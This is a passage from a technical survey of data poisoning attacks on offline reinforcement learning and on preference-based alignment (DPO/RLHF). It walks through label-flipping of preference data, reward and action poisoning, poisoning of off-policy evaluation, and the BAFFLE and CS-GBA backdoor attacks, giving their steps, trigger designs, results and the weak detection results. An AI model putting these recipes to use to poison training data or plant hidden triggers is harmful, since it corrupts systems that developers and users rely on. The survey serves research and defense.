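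In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze this attack on DPO for log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. For a pair of answers, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, z the policy's current margin in favor of the preferred answer, σ the logistic function and β a DPO setting. The pair contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the training gradient. Flipping the preference label changes this to βσ(z)v, a difference of βv, which does not depend on the policy's current weights.

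The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so if the clean data produce a gradient g† at the target policy, the attacker needs flips that together shift the gradient by −g†. This resembles Ma and colleagues' problem, except that their attacker can change a reward by any amount, while this one can only flip labels. Choosing which labels to flip is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

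The features have length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. Yang, Xu and Lai also derive conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested two search methods on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, and both found an attack with 7 flips (14% of the pairs). The policy trained on the flipped labels ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. However, a solution was guaranteed to exist, because they first chose 7 labels to flip and then used the resulting policy as the target. The experiment shows that the methods can recover a hidden attack, but not how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for its content.

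Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, recover a convex problem by letting the attacker change the probability of each label instead of the label itself. Their attack must satisfy one equation per feature of the reward model but has one unknown per labeled pair. If a dataset has far more pairs than the model has features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the set that changes the original labels least. The same calculation can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack without changing its effect. Real labels are whole numbers, though, so an attacker must round the solution and may miss the target slightly.

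An attacker may instead add new pairs. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on how many pairs the attacker needs, a number that Yang, Xu and Lai summarize as growing linearly with the size of the existing dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues assume that the attacker can write answers with any desired difference in features, which is a strong assumption for real text. Their analysis also suggests that when the target is far from the original model, DPO tends to stay closer to the original under attack than RLHF does.

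A flip shifts the gradient by the same amount whichever answer is labeled "preferred", so defenders can calculate the shift too, even from poisoned data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips, and prove a bound on how far the remaining flips can move the gradient. But removing pairs also discards honest labels and biases the policy even when there was no attack. The defense helps most when the attacker targeted the pairs with the largest effect.

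### When the attack is infeasible

For the tabular learner, Ma and colleagues prove that the attack works for any target policy, as long as every action appears in every state at least once. In their proof, the attacker sets the reward to (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others, giving them Q-values of ε and 0 respectively. The two rewards differ by ε, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The attack therefore fits into any range of rewards at least ε wide, so a range check can force the attacker to make larger changes but cannot rule out the attack.

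Missing records are a more serious obstacle, because an attacker who can edit only rewards cannot promote an action that never appears in the dataset. If the learner is pessimistic, the attack may fail even when the action appears a few times.

The learner's model can also make a target policy unreachable. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and the learner assumes the reward is a straight-line function of speed. If the line slopes up, 70 is best, and if it slopes down, 30 is best, so no edit to the rewards can make 50 the single best speed. A tabular learner does not have this limitation because it estimates the reward for each speed separately.

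Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this observation into an exact test for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. Their result concerns online learning, where the attacker alters rewards during T episodes of training. The test computes the largest margin the attacker can give the target policy without changing the rewards of the target actions. If the margin is positive, the attack succeeds at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. If it is zero or negative, the cost grows at least in proportion to T, even when the learner has no special defenses.

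The condition about target actions makes sense online because a learner that has adopted the target policy takes those actions almost all the time, so an attacker who had to alter their rewards would have to keep doing so indefinitely. Offline, the attacker edits a fixed number of records once and can raise the rewards of target actions, which took the least editing in the example with A and B. A dataset could therefore fail the online test for attackability and still be easy to poison. The limit imposed by the features also applies offline, since a learner that fits a straight line still cannot rate 50 km/h highest. This limit may offer little protection in practice, because neural networks can represent far more than straight lines.

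Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, again with online learners. Because the tasks are not linear, they first learned linear features for each one. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure. The test could rate the same task as vulnerable with one set of learned features and robust with another, so a result for one set of features is no guarantee for the task itself.

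## Lowering performance with a small number of altered records

An attacker who only wants to lower the agent's return does not need to make it learn a particular policy, but still has to choose which records to alter. A dataset may contain a million transitions, and altering a small number of them is harder to notice.

### Ranking records by their error

An attacker can rank records by how strongly each one affects the Q-values during training. The temporal-difference (TD) error, δ, is a record's Q-learning target minus the current estimate Q(s, a). The record's training loss is ½δ², which has the gradient −δ∇Q(s, a), so records with large errors tend to change the network most.

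*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) divides a fixed budget among the records according to their errors. If record i has error δᵢ and the attacker changes it by an amount εᵢ, the attacker maximizes Σ|δᵢ|εᵢ while keeping Σεᵢ² within a limit. The best choice is to make each change proportional to the size of the record's error. For two records with errors of 3 and 1 and a limit of 10, changes of 3 and 1 give a total effect of 10, while two equal changes give about 8.9.

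Their experiments on Walker2d show how much each part of the attack contributes. CQL earned an average return of 3,718 on clean data. In the most damaging of seven budget settings, adding random noise to random records reduced this to 3,152. Changing random records in the direction that most increases the error reduced it to 2,129. Choosing high-error records and changing each by the same amount reduced it to 929, and changing them in proportion to their error reduced it to 681.

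IQL lost much less, falling from 1,779 to 1,197 in the same setting. In three of the seven settings, changing high-error records hurt IQL less than making equal changes to random records, possibly because the attacker's error formula takes a maximum over all actions, which IQL never does. Qiu and colleagues also claim that the attack evades statistical and spectral defenses, but they report no detection results.

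### The policy contrast attack

TD errors depend on the attacker's own Q-network, which may differ from the learner's. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid relying on any particular learner. They assume only that it is pessimistic and finds nearly the best policy among those the dataset supports. The attacker then has to change the ranking of those policies, so that a bad one appears better than every good one. This is the policy contrast attack, and it edits only rewards:

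1. The attacker reverses the sign of every reward and trains a policy on the result. This policy is close to the worst one that the data support.
2. The attacker trains a good policy on the original data, then sets the reward to a low value wherever the recorded action is close to that policy's action. Training again on the edited data produces a different good policy. The experiments repeat this until there are five.
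3. The attacker returns to the original data and edits each reward according to the recorded action. If the action is within a distance d of the bad policy's action, the reward rises by Δ₁(1 − distance/d), so the closest actions gain most. If it is instead within d of any good policy's action, the reward becomes −Δ₂. All other rewards stay the same.

In a driving log, the bad policy might accelerate at red lights and the good ones brake. The attacker would then raise the reward in rows that show acceleration at a red light and lower it in rows that show braking. The attacker needs several good policies because a learner penalized for one style of good driving may switch to another. The attack did less damage when Xu and colleagues used only the bonus for bad actions or only the penalty for good ones.

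They limited both the largest change to any reward and the sum of all changes. Each limit equaled what an attacker would need to reverse the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. That random attack was also one of the baselines. The attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the learner's. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and learner | Clean data | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast | All rewards reversed |
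|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack lowered the total score across the six cases by 32%, and random reversal lowered it by 15%. But the results varied widely. On Hopper medium-replay, random reversal did slightly more damage than the policy contrast attack. Two attacks adapted from online reinforcement learning, which build on arbitrary policies instead of supported ones, each did the most damage in one case. One of them reduced IQL's score on HalfCheetah medium-replay to 1.7, compared with 37.8 under the policy contrast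 attack.

The dataset also limits how much an attacker can lower performance by altering rewards. On Walker2d medium, where a single policy generated all the data, even reversing every reward lowered CQL's score by only 14 points. The policy contrast attack lowered it by 9.

This attack requires little knowledge of the learner, but the attacker needs the full dataset and must change it substantially. The total change equals that of reversing almost a third of the rewards. In tests on two datasets, Xu and colleagues halved the limit on each individual change while keeping the total fixed. The damage rose slightly, probably because the attacker could then spread the edits over more records.

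### Removing rare patterns of behavior

An attacker who can edit states and actions can attack the dataset's coverage instead. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio of how often a policy would visit a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. They argue that if this coefficient is C for single steps, it can reach Cˡ for sequences of l steps, so a coefficient of 2 can grow to 32 over five steps. Their upper bound on the error in the Q-values grows by the same factor, so they expect rare sequences to be the most vulnerable part of a dataset.

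Their attack, CSDPC, has four steps:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts all state-action pairs into a few groups. On Walker2d, the best number was eight.
2. The attacker replaces each pair in a short sequence with its group label and merges consecutive repeats. Five steps of driving labeled "straight, straight, straight, turn, turn" become the pattern "straight, turn". Without this merging, long stretches of routine behavior would hide the changes that matter.
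3. The attacker counts how often each pattern occurs and selects the rarest ones, up to the poisoning rate.
4. For each selected sequence, the attacker generates many slightly altered copies and keeps the one whose pattern is most common in the dataset. In the main experiments, no value in a state may change by more than 5% of that state's largest value, and the same limit applies to actions.

The learner then trains on fewer examples of unusual behavior, such as recovering from a stumble, and more examples of routine behavior with slightly wrong values.

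Zhou and colleagues tested CSDPC on the medium datasets for the three walking robots and on 100,000 steps of lane driving in the CARLA simulator. The learners were CQL, behavior cloning, and BCQ and BEAR, two other offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Poisoning 1% of the data cut returns by an average of 83%. To reach the widely quoted figure of 90%, the attacker must first train an agent on the clean data and cluster that agent's internal features instead of the raw states and actions. For CQL on Walker2d, the return fell from 3,132 to 438 when the attacker clustered raw data and to 263 when the attacker clustered features.

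Targeting rare sequences did more damage than choosing sequences at random, by their Q-values, or by how strongly an agent preferred one action. Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than rewriting them, which suggests that lost coverage explains only part of the effect. The coefficient in the theory counts only sequences that appear in the data, so it does not account for patterns that the attack removes completely.

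The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues used only one random seed per environment, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. Behavior cloning lost 89% of its return on Hopper after slight changes to 1% of the data. In another experiment, CQL lost 70% of its return when the attacker had access to only 1% of the Walker2d data. The same experiment includes a poisoning rate of 5% with 1% access, which is possible only if the rate refers to the accessible part. In that case, a 1% rate means about 100 steps in a million. A 70% loss from so few small edits would be extraordinary and needs independent replication.

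### Choosing actions without rewards

Raw driving logs often contain no rewards, which rules out attacks that rank records by Q-values or edit the reward column. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Shapley Action-Poisoning Attack (SAPA) for this case. SAPA looks for the few actions in a trajectory that contributed most to the outcome and replaces them.

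The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. In SAPA, the members are the state-action pairs of one trajectory, and v(C) is the trajectory's expected total score given the pairs in the set C.

Suppose a drive has two steps, a difficult merge and then ordinary lane keeping. The expected score is 4 with neither step known, 10 knowing only that the merge went well, 5 knowing only that the lane keeping went well, and 10 knowing both. The merge adds 6 if counted first and 5 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 5.5. Lane keeping adds 1 or 0, so its value is 0.5, and the attacker would replace the action at the merge.

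SAPA obtains its scores from a small set of expert demonstrations. The attacker trains a classifier to tell expert actions from the actions in the dataset and uses the classifier's output in place of a reward. A generative model then produces a replacement action from the state and a Shapley value. Calculating Shapley values exactly would be impractical for long trajectories because n steps have 2ⁿ subsets, and He and colleagues list computational efficiency as future work.

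The results cover the medium-expert datasets for the three walking robots, each tested with two of four learners (BCQ, CQL, IQL and Decision Transformer). The average score over the six cases was 100.2 on clean data and 23.8 after SAPA. Replacing randomly chosen actions lowered it to 41.4, about three-quarters of the drop that SAPA caused. Choosing actions by their estimated advantage, which requires rewards, lowered it to 25.1, and the difference from SAPA is small compared with the variation in the individual results. SAPA's main benefit is therefore that it does about as much damage without rewards, although it does need the expert demonstrations.

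### Whether the budgets are comparable

The budgets of these attacks are not comparable. Xu and colleagues limit the size of the changes to rewards, while Zhou and colleagues limit the share of the data altered and the size of each change to states and actions. He and colleagues do not state how many actions they replaced. The datasets and learners also differ, so a loss of 90% in one study and 32% in another does not show which attack is stronger.

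Each study's comparison with random selection is more informative, because the other conditions stay mostly the same.

| Attack | Fields altered | Loss with random selection | Loss with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to TD error (CQL, Walker2d) | states, actions or rewards | 43% | 82% |
| Policy contrast (six cases) | rewards | 15% | 32% |
| CSDPC (four tasks, four learners) | states and actions | plotted without figures | 83% or 90% |
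| SAPA (six cases) | actions | 59% | 76% |

Careful selection does more damage than random alteration in every study, but random tests can underestimate that damage by very different amounts. A learner that survives random reward reversal could still lose much of its performance to an attacker who chooses the rewards. For replaced actions, a random test reveals most of the damage.

### Poisoning the evaluation of a policy

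In medicine and finance, testing a policy before release may be too dangerous or expensive, so developers estimate its return from recorded data, a method called off-policy evaluation. An attacker can also poison this data to mislead developers into deploying a bad policy or rejecting a good one.

Importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. To compute a trajectory's weight, it divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the behavior policy's probability at each step, then multiplies these ratios together. Suppose the new policy always takes the recorded actions, and the behavior policy took each one with probability 0.5. Over ten steps, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If an attacker lowers the estimate of the behavior policy's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 at each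 step, the weight becomes 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. Other methods fit Q-values to the data, and bootstrapping can spread an error in these values to the starting states. Hybrid methods combine importance sampling with fitted Q-values.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE, an attack for all three types. The white-box attacker knows the data, the policy under evaluation and the developer's method. For each transition, the attacker computes an influence score, the rate at which the estimated return would change if that transition changed, including the indirect effect of refitting the developer's model. The attacker selects the transitions with the largest scores and moves each one as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the error. If the estimate does not move as intended, the attacker scales the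 changes back.

In one experiment with a simulator of HIV treatment, altering the states in 5% of the transitions lowered the estimate of a policy's value. This could lead a developer to reject a good treatment policy.

| Evaluation method | Type | Error in the estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | Q-values | 334% |
| Weighted doubly robust | hybrid | 118% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | importance sampling | 1.6% |
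| Consistent per-decision importance sampling | importance sampling, normalized weights | 0.2% |
| Weighted importance sampling | importance sampling, normalized weights | 0.006% |

Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalizing the weights, which means dividing by their sum, limits the effect of any one record. But no method was safe in every task. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill, weighted importance sampling had an error of 100%, while the two methods that rely on Q-values had errors below 0.1%. It is unclear how much data was altered for that result, because the introduction attributes errors of this size to altering 3% to 5% of the states, but the caption of the summary table gives the share as 1.0, which would mean every transition. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, per-decision importance sampling had an error of billions of percent, which is large enough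 that any developer would notice it.

Each altered state could move a substantial distance, half the typical distance between two states in the dataset. Even so, random changes of this kind produced almost no error. In the HIV and cancer simulators, choosing transitions at random but moving them in the most harmful direction was nearly as effective as the full attack, so the direction of each change mattered more in those simulators than the choice of transition.

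Detection results were mixed. When the attack targeted the doubly robust method in the cancer simulator, an outlier detector called Isolation Forest flagged every altered transition, but also 26% of the clean ones. A developer with enough data could discard everything it flagged, though this might bias the remaining data. In the HIV simulator, Isolation Forest found only 47% of the altered transitions, and another detector, Local Outlier Factor, found 8%.

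Some developers train a policy offline and then continue training it online. Even an accurate evaluation between the two stages would miss an attack that takes effect only during the second. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, poisoned the offline rewards so that the policy performed normally after offline training but lost much of its performance during online training.

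## Planting hidden triggers in offline reinforcement learning datasets

A policy with a backdoor can also pass an accurate evaluation, because developers cannot test for a trigger they do not know about. BAFFLE (Backdoor Attack for Offline Reinforcement Learning) plants such a backdoor by editing only the dataset. Gong and colleagues present it as the first backdoor attack on offline RL, and researchers use it as a baseline for later attacks.

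### Why lowering rewards is not enough

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a pattern to some training images and changes their labels. The closest equivalent in a driving log would be to add a small sticker to some camera images and lower the rewards in those rows. If the driver braked in those rows, training teaches the learner to avoid that braking near the sticker, but not what to do instead. It might brake more gently or change lanes, either of which could be safe. As Gong and colleagues point out, a low reward makes the recorded action less likely without making a harmful one more likely.

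The attacker therefore needs a harmful action for each chosen state and a way to make the learner prefer it. Searching the dataset for low-reward actions is an unreliable way to find harmful ones, because a reasonably competent policy usually produced the data, and even its lowest-scoring actions may do little harm.

### How BAFFLE builds a poisoned transition

BAFFLE has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a policy on the clean dataset with an ordinary offline algorithm but reverses the objective, so that the policy minimizes the return.
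2. The attacker picks transitions at random, up to the poisoning rate, and feeds each state to this policy, which outputs a harmful action.
3. In each chosen transition, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, replaces the recorded action with the harmful one and records a high reward.
4. The attacker puts the altered transitions in place of the originals and publishes the dataset.

In a driving log, one row might show a clear road and a straight steering wheel. The return-minimizing policy would turn hard toward the curb in that situation. The poisoned row shows the same road with a white square in the corner of the image, and it pairs that hard turn with a high reward.

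The first step works better offline than online because an offline dataset already covers many states, so the attacker can find a harmful action for each one without access to the environment. An online agent that tried to minimize its return would fall over at once and never learn how to fail from other positions. On Walker2d, the return-minimizing policy earned a return of 137, compared with 3,596 for the best policy trained on clean data.

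Gong and colleagues set the false reward at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards. In their experiments, this was high enough to make learners adopt the harmful action. A large number of near-maximum rewards would have looked suspicious. A range check does not detect the false reward because it lies well inside the natural range.

BAFFLE leaves the next state unchanged, so it still follows from the original, sensible action. This probably helps the attack, because the Q-learning target adds the value of the next state to the reward, and the hard turn gets credit for a car that is still safely in its lane. The mismatch between the turn and the outcome may also help defenders, who could detect it with a model of the car's physics.

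### The experiment and its percentages

Gong and colleagues used four D4RL datasets: Hopper medium-expert with two million transitions, HalfCheetah medium and Walker2d medium with one million each, and 100,000 transitions of lane driving in the CARLA simulator. They altered 10% of the transitions in each. For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. For CARLA, the trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel white patch in the top-left corner, which covers less than 1% of the image.

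An attacker could imitate the patch by sticking something to the camera lens, but the robot triggers would require control over the sensor readings. SCAB doesn't require that control because its trigger is another agent's behavior.

Gong and colleagues trained policies on each dataset with nine algorithms: behavior cloning, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC, BCQ, BEAR, AWAC, PLAS-P, and an offline version of SAC. They averaged each policy's return over 100 test episodes.

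The published losses are not plain percentages of the return. Gong and colleagues first rescale returns so that 0 is the return-minimizing policy and 1 is the best clean policy, then compare the rescaled values. The calculation simplifies to

loss = (R − R_trigger) / (R − R_min),

where R is the poisoned policy's return without the trigger, R_trigger its return with the trigger, and R_min the return of the return-minimizing policy. On Hopper, TD3+BC fell from 3,564 to 732, and R_min was 252, so the loss is 2,832 / 3,312, or 85.5%. A loss of 100% means that the policy performs as badly as one trained to fail.

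This scale exaggerates the damage to a policy that never learned the task. On HalfCheetah, offline SAC earned −300 without the trigger and −325 with it. The difference is trivial in a task where good policies earn more than 4,000, but it counts as a loss of 33.8%, because −300 was already close to the minimum of −374.

### Results with and without the trigger

Without the trigger, poisoning lowered performance by an average of 3.4% across the four tasks. Most of this came from Hopper, where performance fell 9.6%, compared with 3.0% or less on each of the other tasks. The largest single drop was about 35%, for BEAR on Hopper, although BEAR's results on that task vary widely even with clean data. Gong and colleagues also tried poisoning rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, which tended to reduce normal performance more, making the attack easier to notice.

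When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, the average losses were 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2d and 47.4% on CARLA. A robot episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the trigger was present for as little as 2% of the time.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the trigger would do the same damage without a backdoor, since an unusual observation can disrupt any neural network. When the trigger appeared at every 20th step, policies trained on clean data lost 3.3% of their performance and poisoned policies lost 27.4%, so most of the effect comes from the poisoning. Adding noise to the observations only reduced the average loss from 31.0% to 30.4% in the policies tested.

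Much of the 47.4% average loss in CARLA comes from policies that were already driving badly. Only behavior cloning, CQL and IQL learned to drive well on the poisoned data, with returns between 400 and 420. Their returns fell by 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, an average of about 27%. BCQ had a return of 221, and the other five algorithms had returns below 50.

### Continuous and spaced triggers

An attacker who can present the trigger only for a limited time must decide when to use it. Gong and colleagues compared a trigger that appears for one step at regular intervals with a trigger that appears once and stays for several steps. The table gives the average loss over nine algorithms.

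| Trigger | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 28.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| Every 20 steps | 39.2% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 17.2% |
| Every 10 steps | 45.8% | 36.2% | 59.9% | 20.1% |
| 5 steps in a row | 44.2% | 10.5% | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| 10 steps in a row | 47.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| 20 steps in a row | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% |

In a robot episode of 1,000 steps, a trigger at every 50th step appears 20 times, which matches the 20 steps of the longest continuous trigger. The continuous trigger did more than twice as much damage on Hopper and more than four times as much on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. CARLA episodes lasted about 200 steps, so the fair comparison there is with a trigger at every tenth step. The continuous trigger again did more than twice as much damage.

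Twenty triggers in a row did more damage on all three robots than 100 isolated ones, placed at every tenth step. The likely reason is that a robot can recover from one bad action before the next, but not from 20 in succession. This suits an attacker who uses a roadside sign as the trigger, because 20 steps last only two seconds in a log with ten rows per second.

### Differences between algorithms

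Every algorithm was vulnerable. The table shows the loss under the 20-step trigger for offline SAC and the algorithms most common in research on poisoned datasets.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | CARLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 86.4% | 41.3% | 76.2% | 35.5% | 59.9% |
| CQL | 48.2% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| IQL | 80.2% | 59.4% | 63.5% | 9.1% | 53.0% |
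| TD3+BC | 85.5% | 53.4% | 76.5% | 32.3% | 61.9% |
| Offline SAC | 0.4% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 94.0% | 44.0% |

Offline SAC has the lowest average loss of the nine algorithms, but only because it learned so little that the trigger had almost no performance to reduce. Its 94.0% loss on CARLA also reflects poor learning, since the policy's normal return was only −16. Among the algorithms that usually learned their tasks, CQL lost the least, followed by IQL, which ranks second mainly because of its small loss on CARLA.

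Behavior cloning ignores rewards, yet its average loss was 59.9%. The false reward is therefore unnecessary against this learner, which copies the harmful actions recorded with the trigger. Correcting the rewards but not the actions would not protect it. Kalra's attack on behavior cloning leaves the actions correct as well, adding triggers only to demonstrations that already show the action the attacker wants. Four of the nine algorithms had a higher average loss than behavior cloning, up to 65.3% for PLAS-P, although Gong and colleagues conclude that behavior cloning is more vulnerable than other methods.

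### Attempts to remove or detect the backdoor

Developers often fine-tune a policy on new data before using it, which might overwrite a backdoor. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned policies on the clean transitions that the attack had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time. Performance with the trigger present improved by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah and 1.2% on CARLA, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2d. The clean data probably contain few states that resemble the triggered ones, so fine-tuning does little to change the policy's behavior when the trigger is present.

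Gong and colleagues also tested three detection methods from image classification. Activation clustering feeds observations to the policy and records the activity of the network's next-to-last layer. It reduces each record to three numbers and sorts the records into two groups. If the smaller group contains less than 35% of the observations, the method flags that group as poisoned. The spectral method removes the observations whose activity deviates most from the usual pattern. The user sets how many to remove. Gong and colleagues set it to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned observations, which a real defender would not know.

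They score these two methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged observations that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned observations that are flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over both methods and all nine algorithms, the scores were 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on HalfCheetah, 0.21 on Walker2d and 0.34 on CARLA. If 10% of the observations are poisoned, flagging 12% of all observations at random would score about 0.11, so the detectors were no better than guesswork on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

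Some results were better than the averages. On CARLA, activation clustering with CQL found every poisoned image and raised no false alarms. With IQL it also found every one, at 89% precision, and with TD3+BC it found 91%, at 92% precision. With AWAC, BCQ and BEAR, it found none. A developer could train CQL on a dataset just to screen it, whichever algorithm they plan to deploy. This would have worked on CARLA, where a white patch stands out from the surrounding pixels, but activation clustering with CQL found nothing on HalfCheetah.

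The third method, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. It identified one of nine poisoned policies on Walker2d, one on CARLA and none on the other two tasks. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that always forces the same output, whereas BAFFLE's trigger leads to a different harmful action in each state.

After reviewers asked for a more recent defense, Gong and colleagues added one that Bharti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. It removes anything from each observation that does not fit the main patterns in clean observations, then passes the rest to the policy. With the trigger present, the defense raised BEAR's return on HalfCheetah from 3,090 to 4,021, close to the 4,100 it earned without the trigger, and restored behavior cloning on CARLA to its normal level. But it raised behavior cloning's return on Hopper only from 911 to 1,502, compared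 with 3,544 without the trigger. Most other policies changed little, and several became slightly worse.

### Why pessimistic learners resist unusual actions and triggers

The reviewers also criticized BAFFLE for choosing transitions at random. Gong and colleagues replied that random choice leaves no pattern for a defender to find, but conceded that a better strategy might strengthen the attack. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose such a strategy in *CS-GBA*. They argue that random poisoning wastes much of the budget and that pessimistic algorithms tend to discount crude backdoors.

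CQL, IQL and BCQ all steer a policy away from actions that the data do not support. This would not obviously stop a backdoor, because the recorded data now include the attacker's harmful actions. If a learner kept a separate table entry for each state, CQL would raise the value of the harmful action in a triggered state, as it does for any recorded action.

A neural network, however, generalizes across similar states. Suppose 100 poisoned rows show a hard turn on a clear road and 5,000 clean rows show straight driving on almost the same road. Unless the network separates the two groups sharply, it treats the hard turn as an action with little support in the data, and pessimism makes the learner less likely to choose it despite the high reward. The learner is more likely to accept a slight drift toward the curb, because it is closer to the straight driving in the clean rows.

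The choice of trigger involves a similar compromise. If the network cannot distinguish triggered states from normal ones, the backdoor either fails or spoils normal driving. A reading of 900 km/h would be easy to distinguish, but a simple filter would catch it. Zhao and colleagues claim that pessimistic algorithms also penalize such extreme triggers. This is less well supported, because CQL's penalty applies to actions, not states, and their experiments include no extreme trigger.

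### How CS-GBA chooses states, triggers and actions

CS-GBA (Critical Sample-based Gradient-guided Backdoor Attack) requires the full dataset but no knowledge of the learner. It differs from BAFFLE at each stage:

1. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean data and selects the 5% of transitions with the largest TD errors. Qiu and colleagues rank records in the same way in their attack on overall performance, and the two groups share several members.
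2. The attacker finds a state variable that is strongly correlated with others and sets it to its 95th percentile, without changing the other variables.
3. Starting from the recorded action, the attacker takes a few small steps in the direction that lowers the Q-value most. The resulting action is worse than the original but still close to it.
4. The attacker records a high reward. The description of the method gives the maximum reward, while the pseudocode gives the 75th percentile, as in BAFFLE.

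A car's speed and engine RPM usually rise together. A trigger of this kind might be a speed reading of 110 km/h while every other reading fits a car in slow traffic. This combination rarely occurs in normal driving, but each value is plausible by itself, so a filter that checks one variable at a time misses it.

### CS-GBA compared with BAFFLE

Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on the medium datasets for the three walking robots, with CQL, IQL and BCQ as learners. BAFFLE altered 10% of the transitions and CS-GBA 5%. The table gives raw returns, with BAFFLE's figure first in each pair. If an attack succeeds, the agent's return is high without the trigger and low with it.

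| Dataset and learner | No trigger | Every 10 steps | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, CQL | 3,402 / 3,430 | 1,336 / 452 | 2,175 / 1,791 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1,227 / 1,429 | 511 / 141 | 825 / 829 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 2,052 / 2,035 | 1,081 / 372 | 2,015 / 1,169 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 4,695 / 4,726 | 2,944 / 2,873 | 4,576 / 4,371 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 4,641 / 4,672 | 3,367 / 2,395 | 4,527 / 4,467 |
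| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 4,591 / 4,607 | 3,569 / 3,288 | 4,484 / 4,425 |
| Hopper, CQL | 951 / 1,941 | 29 / 33 | 786 / 1,256 |
| Hopper, IQL | 1,006 / 1,057 | 37 / 35 | 865 / 826 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,157 / 2,174 | 2,043 / 1,139 | 1,784 / 1,872 |

Zhao and colleagues used the same six trigger schedules as Gong and colleagues, for a total of 54 comparisons. CS-GBA produced the lower triggered return in 34 of the 36 comparisons on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but in only 8 of the 18 on Hopper. Many of the differences are small, and the tables do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

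With CQL on Hopper, BAFFLE always produced a lower return than CS-GBA when the trigger was present, but it also cut the return without the trigger from about 2,000 to 951. A developer would probably reject such a policy before deployment. CS-GBA left the return without the trigger at 1,941 and reduced it to 33 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step.

CS-GBA's best results depend on frequent triggers. On Walker2d, a trigger at every 10th step cut CQL's return to 452, but a trigger at every 20th step left it at 3,166, close to its normal level.

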